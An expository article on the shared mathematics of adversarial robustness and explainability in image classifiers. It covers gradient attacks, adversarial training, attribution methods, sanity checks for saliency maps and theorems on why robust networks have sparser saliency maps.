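# Tools shared by adversarial robustness and explainability research on neural networks

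## Adversarial examples, explanation methods and what they share

Researchers in adversarial robustness look for small changes to an input that make a neural network answer wrongly, and for ways to train networks that withstand such changes. Researchers in explainability try to work out which parts of an input, or which components inside the network, produced an answer. Security concerns drove much of the work on robustness, while debugging and accountability drove much of the work on explainability, but both fields study how a network's output depends on its input. For most networks, the basic tool for studying this is a derivative, which is nearly the same in both fields.

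Some explainability research openly borrows adversarial examples from robustness research. The survey *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) lists them among the methods for interpreting networks, since they expose where a network is vulnerable. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, go further and use them to map the geometry of what a network has learned. Using an explanation to find out why a network is fragile is harder to get right, because the diagnosis can be no better than the explanation.

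### Classifiers, scores and perturbation budgets

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns one of a fixed set of labels. For an image, x is a long list of pixel values. A neural classifier processes the list in layers, and its last layer outputs one number per label, the score (or logit) zₖ for label k. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

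and the network answers with the most probable label. Every point in the space of inputs therefore belongs to the region of some label, and the decision boundary is the surface where two regions meet. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability.

The input gradient of a score zₖ is the list of its partial derivatives ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ, one per input feature. Each derivative measures how fast the score changes as that feature increases and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the weight gradients during training, also computes the input gradient in a single backward pass.

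An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the network gives a wrong answer even though the correct answer has not changed. The usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses, is a pair of panda photographs that look identical, one of which the network mislabels.

The stated limit is the perturbation budget ε, which must be given with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of the change δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry of δ, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Shifting each of the 784 pixels of a small handwritten digit by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a change of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget therefore spreads a faint change over the whole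 image, while an attacker with an ℓ1 budget gains more by changing a few pixels by a large amount.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues separate two versions of the attacker's problem. The attacker can look for the smallest δ that crosses the decision boundary, which gives a distance for each input, or fix ε and look for the δ within it that raises the loss most. TheNLP-independent summary figure for the second version is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried within the budget. Weak attacks overstate this figure, so a serious test of a defence uses an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. Neither version covers trojans, which are faults planted in a network so that a chosen trigger in the input produces a chosen wrong output. The trigger may be large and plainly visible.

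### Attacks that follow the gradient

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found adversarial examples in deep networks by treating the search as an optimisation problem. For an image x and a wrong label l, they wanted the smallest change r such that the network answers l on x + r and every pixel stays in its allowed range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum instead,

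c·‖r‖ + L(θ, x + r, l),

and varied the weight c until the solution was an image that the network labels l. They succeeded on every sample they tried, for every network they studied. In the sample of altered photographs they published for AlexNet, an image classifier of the period, the network called every one an ostrich.

Random changes are far less effective than adversarial ones. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, which made them hardly readable, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to 0%. Many of the adversarial examples also worked on networks other than the one they were made for. The share that transferred between pairs of small digit classifiers ranged from 2% to 87%.

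Running an optimiser for each image was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x̃ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Each pixel changes by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In the paper's best-known illustration, ε = 0.007 was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a much larger network, classified a photograph.

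They attribute the success of such a crude step to linearity. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m, then moving every input by ε in the right direction shifts the score by εmn. With ε = 0.1, m = 0.1 and the 784 pixels of a digit, each pixel changes the score by about 0.01, and together they change it by 7.84. Zero-mean noise of the same size mostly cancels out. The arithmetic shows that even a linear model can be fragile, though it doesn't establish that linearity is the main cause of the vulnerability in deep networks.

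Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the budget and iterate

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where α is a small step size and Π projects the result back into the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ budget the projection simply clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. To see whether a gradient search can be trusted, they restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. They also conceded that some isolated, much worse point could exist that no gradient search finds, so a network that survives PGD has passed a strong test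 and has no proof of safety.

Adversarial training uses the attack as part of the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over pairs (x, y) in the data, of max { L(θ, x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }.

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the images that PGD returns. Their best MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks in their suite. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 46%. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained against the one-step attack and cut the error on one-step examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on adversarial examples also tend to have cleaner saliency maps, which is one reason researchers in the two fields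 took an interest in each other's work.

### The shared quantity in a linear score

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, introduced gradient saliency maps for image classifiers in December 2013, the same month the paper by Szegedy and colleagues appeared. A saliency map is a picture of an attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to an output. Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear score, w·x + b, where the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image x₀ a linear function approximates it, with the input gradient at x₀ as its weights. They therefore used the magnitude of the gradient at each pixel as its importance. They also interpreted a large derivative as marking a pixel where a very small change moves the score a lot. An attacker can use the same derivatives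 to choose which pixels to change.

A three-feature example shows the overlap. A linear model has the score w·x with w = (2, −1, 0.5), and a positive score means "yes". For the input x = (1, 1, 1), the score is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the answer is yes. The gradient is w for every input, so the saliency map is (2, −1, 0.5), or (2, 1, 0.5) in magnitudes. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.5 can change each feature by at most 0.5. The attacker lowers the score most by moving each feature 0.5 against the sign of its weight, which gives x̃ = (0.5, 1.5, 0.5). The score becomes 1 − 1.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, and the answer flips. The drop of 1.75 is ε times the ℓ1 norm of w, or 0.5 × 3.5. Of the eight ways to move all three features by 0.5, only this one flips the answer.

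How much of w the attacker uses depends on the norm of the budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, only the signs matter. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker uses both signs and magnitudes by moving along −w, and reaches the boundary at a distance of 1.5 / 2.29, about 0.65. Under an ℓ1 budget, the attacker changes only the first feature, which has the largest weight, and reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.75. The fast gradient sign method keeps only the signs, while the saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues keeps only the magnitudes.

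Two other kinds of explanation are closely related to the attack. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that would have changed the decision. It differs from an adversarial example mainly in that the change must be meaningful. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision however the other features vary within a stated range. In the example, the score stays at 0.75 or more when the first feature is held at 1 and the other two vary by up to 0.5, so the first feature alone is an abductive explanation. The second feature alone is also one, even though it contributes negatively to the score.

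In a network with many labels, the attacker's gradient and the explainer's gradient are no longer identical. The attacker differentiates the loss, and for the usual cross-entropy loss the chain rule gives

∇ₓL = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)·∇ₓzₖ,

where yₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. The attacker follows a weighted mixture of the saliency maps of all the scores, with a negative weight on the correct label's map. A saliency map of the correct label alone can therefore miss which rival label is about to win. Distance limits the overlap too. Mądry and colleagues found that the correlation between successful perturbations and the gradient at the original image weakens as the perturbations grow, and some perturbations even point against the gradient. A saliency map is a guide to small budgets.

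Goodfellow and colleagues tested essentially a larger version of the linear example. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 according to the sign of its weight raised the error rate to 99%. The weights explain such a model's decision completely and exactly, but Goodfellow and colleagues observed that the best perturbation looks to a human unrelated to 3s and 7s, so even an exact explanation can fail to look sensible.

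### Attribution methods

Gradient × input is a simple variant of the plain gradient that multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. In the linear example with x = (1, 1, 1), it gives (2, −1, 0.5), which sums to the score of 1.5. The values sum to the score for linear functions like this one, but not in general. The method also gives zero to any feature whose value is zero, even though an attacker can change that feature.

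Both methods fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(t) is t for positive t and 0 otherwise. The function climbs with slope 1 up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, so x gets no credit at all, although going from x = 0 to x = 2 took the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, chooses a baseline x′ that stands for an absent input (a black image, say) and adds up the gradients along the straight line from x′ to x:

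IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

For the flat example with baseline 0, the function has slope 1 on the first half of the line and slope 0 on the second. The integral is 1/2, and the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1. The attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice the method takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

Both 0 and 1 are correct here, but they measure different things. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 cannot change the output at x = 2, and the gradient of 0 correctly reflects that. With a budget of 1.5, the attacker could bring x down to 0.5 and halve the output, but a one-step gradient attack from x = 2 would not move because the gradient there is 0. PGD from a uniformly random start would land on the slope one time in six. The zero gradient of a saturated network can therefore make it look robust under a careless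 attack and insensitive to its input in a saliency map.

Completeness makes integrated gradients useful for comparing a clean input with its attacked version. In the linear example, with the clean input as the baseline, the attributions for x̃ are (−1, −0.5, −0.25), which account exactly for the drop of 1.75. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) applies integrated gradients to malware detectors. However, the attributions depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that for f = x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature 1/2, while the baseline (1, 0) gives the second feature all of the attribution. Their survey concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions like the choice of baseline. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation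 between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser level, on the last convolutional layer of an image network, which holds a stack of feature maps Aₖ, each a small grid of activations. It averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight αₖ, then forms

ReLU(Σₖ αₖ·Aₖ)

at each position and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The output is a smooth patch over the region that supports the class. It cannot show a perturbation's pixel pattern, since the grid is too coarse, but it can show whether an attack has moved the region that the network's answer rests on.

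Other methods never touch a gradient. They hide parts of the input and watch the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this by covering one portion of an image at a time. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, splits the input into segments, hides random combinations of them, and fits a small linear model to the network's answers, with more weight on combinations close to the original. The coefficients are the explanation. SHAP takes its rule from the Shapley value in game theory, which divides a joint payoff among players. With d features and v(S) the output when only the features in S are present, feature i receives

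φᵢ = Σ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

summed over all sets S without i. This is the average change that feature i makes when features arrive in random order. The exact sum needs on the order of 2ᵈ evaluations, so KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, samples combinations and solves a weighted regression.

The user decides how to represent "absent" features. Sarpong and Commey describe two main options. The first fills in the missing values from a reference regardless of the other features, and the second averages over values that go with the features still present. The two give the same result only when the features are independent. The first can also create inputs unlike any in the training data.

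An advantage of LIME and SHAP for robustness work is that they need only the network's outputs. Their weakness is that hiding a feature can change it by more than an attacker is allowed to. In the linear example, hiding the first feature lowers the score from 1.5 to −0.5, but it changes that feature by 1, twice the attacker's budget, and leaves the other two unchanged. An ℓ∞ attack makes small changes to all features at once, so the segments whose removal lowers the score most need not be the ones an attacker exploits.

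### Methods that look at internal components

Feature visualisation searches for an input that strongly excites a chosen part of the network. Simonyan and colleagues look for the image I that maximises

z(I) − λ‖I‖₂²,

the score of a class minus a penalty on the size of the image, by gradient ascent on the pixels with the weights fixed. The procedure is very close to an attack. It starts from a blank image instead of a photograph, and the penalty takes the place of the budget. That freedom makes it informative about what a class score responds to in general and weak on how the network behaves near real images.

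A looser form picks the real images that activate a unit most strongly. Szegedy and colleagues used it in the same 2013 paper and found that random directions in a layer's activations gave groups of images just as coherent as single units did. If meaning belongs to directions rather than individual units, inspecting units one at a time can easily mislead. Superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions, suggests the same.

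A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to test whether they carry a particular piece of information. It is often linear, in which case it learns a single direction in the activations. Comparing its results on clean and attacked inputs at each layer can show where an attack distorts the information needed for the final answer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

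Sparse autoencoders look for many directions at once, without labels. A second network learns to rewrite each activation vector a as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary,

a ≈ b + Σⱼ fⱼ·dⱼ,

where the dⱼ are learned directions and almost all the fⱼ are zero for any one input. Training usually penalises both the reconstruction error and the number or size of active features. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats the technique as a form of dictionary learning, an older idea from signal processing. With the dictionary in hand, a researcher can list which features an attack switches on or off. Anything the reconstruction drops is invisible to this method, including any small component that an attacker happens to exploit.

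Ablation means switching off a component, such as a unit, a channel or a dictionary feature, and recording what changes. Ablation-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, weights each channel by the fraction of the class score lost when that channel is set to zero. If switching off a channel makes an attack fail while accuracy on clean inputs holds, that is direct evidence that the attack depends on the channel. An ablation with no effect is weaker evidence that the component is unimportant, because another component may have taken over.

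Interventions of this kind can also test attribution methods. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scores 116 sparse-autoencoder features with SHAP, integrated gradients and the weights of a probe, then checks the scores by steering (changing a feature's activation and measuring the effect). In the study's linear arm, the importance scores from SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of only 0.256 with the measured effect, and their signs barely predicted its direction. The probe weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.410. Correlations of this size may be enough to shortlist features for a steering experiment, but they are too low to make the experiment unnecessary.

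### Faithfulness and the randomised-weights check

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computes, rather than what looks plausible to a person. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires a faithful saliency map to mark all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Researchers don't know the correct regions for a real network, so they test faithfulness indirectly.

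Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the best-known check of saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a saliency map for a trained network, then replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down, and recomputed the map at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that hardly changes did not show what the trained network had learned. They ran the check on Inception v3, a large image classifier, and on smaller networks, and measured the similarity of the maps with rank correlation and two image-comparison scores.

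The gradient and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass and gives crisp, attractive pictures, did not change at all, and neither did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Integrated gradients and gradient × input changed partially. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights, but the signs of the attributions scrambled almost at once. The outline remains because gradient × input is zero wherever a pixel is zero, whatever the weights, so on a digit with a black background some of the outline comes from the image itself.

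A companion check randomises the labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to over 95% accuracy on shuffled labels, which requires memorising the labels, and compared the resulting maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation still assigned positive relevance across most of the digit.

Checking whether an explanation map depends on a network's weights is directly useful in robustness research. A standard network and an adversarially trained one with the same architecture differ only in their weights, so a map that does not depend on the weights cannot show which network is robust.

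Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that guided backpropagation's result on these checks depends largely on the choice of task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network and a trained one may both correctly highlight it. They built tasks where the correct map is known and should differ from a random network's. In one, an image pairs two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant half and passed.

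Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise a more damaging objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The check rewards dissimilarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and they prove that a map of uncorrelated noise achieves close to the best possible score under a standard similarity measure. Gradients in deep networks look rather like noise, which may be part of why they do so well. Randomising only the top layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, no weights above them can make the patch matter, so a faithful map should stay blank there before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues covered image regions in order of attributed importance, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking from randomised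 weights. However, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that the results of covering regions shift with the size of the regions, what replaces them, and which class's confidence the tester records.

Researchers still use the check, but with more care about what it measures. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies it at several depths on 565 images. On a fully randomised network, LIME and KernelSHAP return constant maps because the output no longer depends on the image segments, and the paper counts these as similarity 0 by convention. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applies the check to networks that plan vehicle routes one stop at a time. Disturbing the stop with the highest attribution flipped the decision in about half of the steps. The flip rate was at least about 3.5 times the rate with random weights for one family of encoders, but only 1.7 times for another, so part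 of that encoder's saliency came from its architecture rather than from learning. Three attribution methods were almost equally faithful by this measure but highlighted different kinds of feature.

The randomised-weights check is best read as a test that can disqualify a map for a given task and network but cannot certify one. Reported results for integrated gradients differ. Adebayo and colleagues found the method's pictures misleading, Sarpong and Commey list it as passing, and Binder and colleagues cite work in which it fails on absolute values but passes when the signs are kept. A robustness diagnosis needs a second kind of evidence, ideally an attack or an ablation that confirms what the map suggests, especially since an adversary can alter the explanation itself with changes too small to see.

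### What each method can diagnose

The blind spots of each method follow from what it computes.

| Method | What it needs | What it shows | Robustness question it can answer | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Access to the weights; one backward pass | Rate of change of a score with each feature, at one input | Which small changes move this score fastest? | Weaknesses further away; flat regions that hide a nearby slope |
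| Gradient × input | As for the gradient | First-order contribution of each feature | Which features now present does the score rest on? | Sensitive features whose current value is zero; flat regions |
| Integrated gradients | Access to the weights; a baseline; 20 to 300 gradient computations | Exact split of the output difference between baseline and input | Which features account for the drop from a clean input to its attacked version? | Steepness at the input itself; anything off the chosen path |
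| Grad-CAM | A convolutional network and its last feature maps | Coarse region that supports a class | Did the attack move the region behind the answer? | Pixel-level patterns; changes in earlier layers |
| LIME | Outputs only; many queries; a choice of segments | Linear summary of what hiding segments does | Does the answer hang on one part of the input, such as a visible trigger? | Faint changes spread over the whole input |
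| SHAP | Outputs only, in its general form; a reference; many queries | Average contribution of each feature over combinations | Which features carry the decision, relative to the reference? | Faint spread-out changes; interactions that the average hides |
| Feature visualisation | Access to the weights; repeated gradient steps | An input that strongly excites a unit or class | What pattern drives this score up when nothing limits the change? | Behaviour close to real inputs |
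| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | Whether a layer carries a given piece of information | At which layer does an attack distort that information? | Whether the network uses it; information nobody labelled |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large set of activations; a second trained network | The few dictionary features active on an input | Which internal features does an attack switch on or off? | Whatever the reconstruction leaves out |
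| Ablation | The ability to edit activations or weights | What changes when a component is off | Does this failure depend on this component? | Components with a backup; effects that need several components at once |

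## Proofs about gradients and saliency maps

Adversarially trained networks have cleaner saliency maps than those of normally trained networks. Several groups have proved results that partly explain why, mostly for models far simpler than the networks in which researchers first saw the effect.

Papers use "cleaner" and "more interpretable" for three different properties. A sparse map concentrates most of its magnitude on a few pixels. A perceptually aligned map shows a person the object that decides the label. A faithful map marks the pixels the network relies on. A map can have some of these properties and lack others. For example, an edge detector's output is easy to recognise but contains no information about the network. If a network classifies photographs by one corner pixel, a map that marks only that pixel is sparse and faithful but looks meaningless to a person.

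### Alignment between an image and its gradient

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, tried to put a number on how much a saliency map resembles its image. For an image x and a score Ψ, they define the alignment

α(x) = |x·∇Ψ(x)| / ‖∇Ψ(x)‖₂,

which is the length of x times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and the gradient. They compare it with the robustness ρ(x), the Euclidean distance from x to the decision boundary.

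For a linear two-class model with score w·x, the alignment between an image x and its gradient equals the length of the smallest change that flips the model's answer. The gradient is w at every x, so the alignment is |w·x| / ‖w‖₂. To flip the answer, a change δ must move the score by at least |w·x|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, δ moves the score by at most ‖δ‖₂·‖w‖₂, so its length must be at least |w·x| / ‖w‖₂. A step along w or −w achieves this minimum. Among images of equal length, the model is therefore most robust on those closest in direction to w or −w.

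A constant term b breaks the equality because it changes the distance to |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂ but doesn't change the alignment. The biases of a neural network have the same effect. Etmann and colleagues prove that any logit of a ReLU network equals x·∇Ψ(x) plus the sum of the biases, each multiplied by the logit's derivative with respect to it. With many labels, they estimate the distance to the boundary by taking the gap between the winning score and its closest rival and dividing it by the length of the gap's gradient. In a network without biases, this estimate equals the alignment of the gap's gradient. With biases, it exceeds the alignment by at most a bias term. Using the ordinary saliency map of the winning label instead of the gap's gradient loosens the bound further, by an amount that depends on the angle between the two.

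They tested the relation on networks trained with a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient, a method called double backpropagation. They varied the strength of the penalty to produce 16 networks for MNIST and a series of 50-layer ResNet50 networks for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median robustness. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off. For individual images, distance and alignment were highly correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. A well-aligned map for one photograph is therefore no evidence that the network is robust on that photograph.

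Etmann and colleagues trace the differences to how linear each network is. In the ImageNet networks, the alignment's share of the upper bound grew from below 0.55 to almost 0.85 as robustness increased, so the networks were becoming more like the linear model in the proof. In the MNIST networks, the bias terms became dominant at high robustness, about where the alignment levelled off.

Alignment is also a rough proxy for what people see. It measures resemblance to the whole image, background included, and depends on how the image is encoded. For example, x = (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and w = (2, 0, 0, 0) give a score of 3 and an alignment of 3/2 = 1.5. Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel and adding a constant of 1 to the score leaves every decision and distance unchanged, but the alignment drops to 1. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability, and their theorem does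 not determine whether a map is sparse.

### The dual norm

Sparsity depends on the norm of the attacker's budget. If an attacker must keep ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the largest possible change in a linear score w·x is the maximum of w·δ over all such δ. This equals ε·‖w‖⋆, where

‖w‖⋆ = max { w·δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 }

is called the dual norm of w.

Since w·δ is at most Σ|wᵢ|·|δᵢ|, the best attacks are those in the earlier three-feature example. An ℓ∞ attacker moves every feature by ε and changes the score by ε·Σ|wᵢ|, so the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. An ℓ1 attacker moves only the feature with the largest |wᵢ|, by ε, and changes the score by ε·maxᵢ|wᵢ|, so the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument above.

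A model with sparse weights (2, 0, 0, 0) and a model with even weights (1, 1, 1, 1) both give the input x = (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) a score of 3. Both weight vectors have Euclidean length 2. The size of the smallest attack that reaches the boundary is the score divided by the dual norm of the weight vector.

| Attack norm | Dual norm | Smallest attack, sparse weights | Smallest attack, even weights |
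|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 3 / 2 = 1.5 | 3 / 4 = 0.75 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 3 / 2 = 1.5 | 3 / 2 = 1.5 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 3 / 2 = 1.5 | 3 / 1 = 3 |

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 1 lowers the sparse model's score to 1 and the even model's to −1, so only the even model fails. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 reverses the result, lowering the sparse model's score to −1 and the even model's to 1. Alignment is 1.5 for both models, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Both gradients are also perfectly faithful, as in any linear model. Sparse gradients are a defence against attackers who change every pixel slightly. Where attackers change a few features a lot, as they often do with malware, evenly spread attributions are a better sign of robustness.

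*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) extends the calculation to any network with a differentiable loss. To first order in ε, the best attack raises the loss by ε·‖∇ₓL‖⋆. For small ε, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs is therefore the same as ordinary training with an added penalty of (ε/2)·‖∇ₓL‖⋆, where the norm is ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks. The result holds for networks of any depth, but only when ε is small enough that the gradient stays nearly constant across the allowed perturbations.

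Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also correct a calculation by Goodfellow and colleagues, who treated the average weight as fixed and concluded that the damage grows in proportion to the number of pixels d. Networks usually start training with weights of size about 1/√d, so the ℓ1 norm of the weights, and with it the damage, grows like √d instead. With 784 pixels, a single output neuron starts with weights of about 1/28, and an ℓ∞ attack of size ε moves its output by about 28ε. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same growth for a wide class of ReLU networks before training. In their experiments, the growth persisted after training but weakened under strong regularisation.

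A network can lower the ℓ1 norm by shrinking all the entries together, so a penalty on that norm doesn't alone explain sparsity. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) identifies which entries shrink in a one-layer network. With labels y = ±1, it measures the strength of feature xᵢ by the average of y·xᵢ. An ℓ∞ attacker replaces y·xᵢ in the training update for the weight wᵢ with y·xᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ). When ε = 0.1, a feature with strength 0.05 therefore loses weight on average, while one with strength 0.5 can still gain weight. The proof assumes a convex loss, centred features, and a group of features that is independent of the others once the label is given. It describes the average effect of one training step, not the finished model. For one-layer networks it is direct evidence of sparsity, since integrated gradients multiplies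 each weight by the feature's distance from the baseline, so a zero weight gives a zero attribution.

Their second theorem concerns stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. For the same one-layer models, the ℓ∞ adversarial loss exactly equals the ordinary loss plus the largest possible ℓ1 norm of the integrated gradients between x and a point within the budget. This follows from completeness, the property that the attributions sum to the change in the loss. The worst attack pushes every feature in the direction that increases the loss, so the attributions all have the same sign and their magnitudes also sum to that change.

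This is stability of the attributed change in loss, which is weaker than stability of the gradient. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, consider f(x) = H(w·x) with a smooth function H. Its gradient is H′(w·x)·w, and moving from x to x′ changes the gradient by at most

sup|H″| · ‖w‖₂² · ‖x′ − x‖₂.

The bound depends on the curvature H″ and the size of the weights. Adversarial training directly reduces slopes but has no term for curvature, so a robust network can have small gradients that still change quickly from one input to the next. The bound does not cover ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero.

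### Total variation and sparse maps

For a loss that simply counts errors, there is an exact account of adversarial training that needs no small-budget approximation. A point counts as an error under attack if the classifier already gets it wrong, or if the classifier gets it right but the boundary is less than ε away. Hence

error under attack = ordinary error + share of correctly classified points within ε of the boundary.

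*The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021) proves this for two-class problems under any measure of distance. It also shows that the last term, divided by ε, behaves like a perimeter, roughly the length of the boundary weighted by how many data points lie near it. This perimeter depends on the boundary's direction and the attacker's norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget in the plane, a diagonal stretch of boundary exposes about 1.4 times as many points as a horizontal or vertical stretch of the same length, because a diagonal unit vector has an ℓ1 norm of about 1.4. Robust classifiers should therefore tend to have boundaries parallel to the axes, where the gradient has a single nonzero entry. However, the theorem allows classifiers of any shape, while a network of a given size can represent only some of them.

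Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, carry the idea over to two-layer ReLU networks trained on n examples with labels 0 and 1. Their objective is

R(f) + ε·TV_ε(f) + λ·W(θ),

where R is the average training loss and W is weight decay, half the sum of the squared weights. The middle term is a total variation:

TV_ε(f) = (1/n) · [ Σ over label 0 of (max f − f(xᵢ))/ε + Σ over label 1 of (f(xᵢ) − min f)/ε ],

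with each maximum and minimum taken over the points within ε of xᵢ. It measures how far an attacker can push each score in the wrong direction, per unit of budget. By the dual-norm argument, each summand is close to ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖⋆ when ε is small.

Theorem 1 describes what happens as the number of examples and the width m of the network grow without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero. The budget must shrink slowly enough that (log n)^(3/2)/(ε√n) and 1/(ε√m) both vanish, and the ratio λ/ε must approach some positive number α. Then, with probability one, a subsequence of the optimal networks converges to a function that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such functions, minimises

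∫ ‖∇f(x)‖⋆ · (μ₀(x) + μ₁(x)) dx + α·[f].

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the densities of the data with each label. The Barron semi-norm [f] is the smallest weight decay penalty of any infinitely wide two-layer network that represents f. For ℓ∞ attacks, the integral is the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

For a linear function, the penalty reduces to ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. It equals 2 + 2α for the sparse weights from the table and 4 + 2α for the even weights, so it favors the sparse ones. For ℓ2 attacks, the penalty is 2 + 2α for both, so it favors neither. Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with points in a square where labels in a central region are assigned by coin toss. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary through that region that fit the noise. Training with the total-variation term and ℓ∞ adversarial training both produced boundaries with long stretches parallel to the axes. With ℓ2 attacks, the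 boundaries ran roughly diagonally.

The theorem is further from practice than the illustration suggests. Lunk and colleagues call their objective only loosely equivalent to adversarial training. It matches the version of Mądry and colleagues for the zero-one loss, but for the usual cross-entropy loss it is a variant that gave similar results in their tests. The proof covers two labels and one hidden layer, and it requires weight decay to be as strong as the adversarial penalty. It also applies only in the limit. In their example of a valid schedule, m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3), the quantity (log n)^(3/2)/(ε√n) must approach zero, but it grows until n is about 8,100 and is still about 1.5 at a trillion examples.

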